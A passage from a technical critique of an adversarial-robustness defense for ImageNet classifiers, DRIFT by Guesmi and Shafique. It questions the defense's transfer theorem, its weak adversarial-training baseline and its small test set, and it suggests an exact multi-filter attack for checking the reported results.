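Almost all of the robustness to informed attackers came from the gradient penalties. Without these penalties, the adversarially trained filters kept 75.66% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the filters, but only 3.70% against one who used EOT.

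Guesmi and Shafique also give a theorem that adversarial examples transfer poorly between filters whose gradients point in different directions. The theorem covers perturbations made against one filter, but an EOT attacker makes them against all the filters together. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are all at right angles. A step along their average then raises each filter's loss half as fast as an equal step along that filter's own gradient. To a first approximation, the differences in direction therefore only halve the attacker's effective perturbation budget. An undefended ImageNet classifier has almost no accuracy left at 2/255, so halving the budget shouldn't by itself preserve 50% accuracy at 4/255. Either the filters also made the classifier less sensitive, or the attack had trouble finding the best direction.

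The comparison with adversarial training is also weak. The adversarially trained ResNet in the same test kept only 16.32% accuracy under PGD, while Rice and colleagues reached 37.3% on ImageNet at the same budget. The test set seems to have had only about 189 images, since many of the ResNet's reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/189. That would give a margin of error of around seven points. DRIFT should be much easier to check than DIGN. If each prediction uses one of the four filters, an attacker can compute all four gradients exactly and run a long attack on the sum of their losses.
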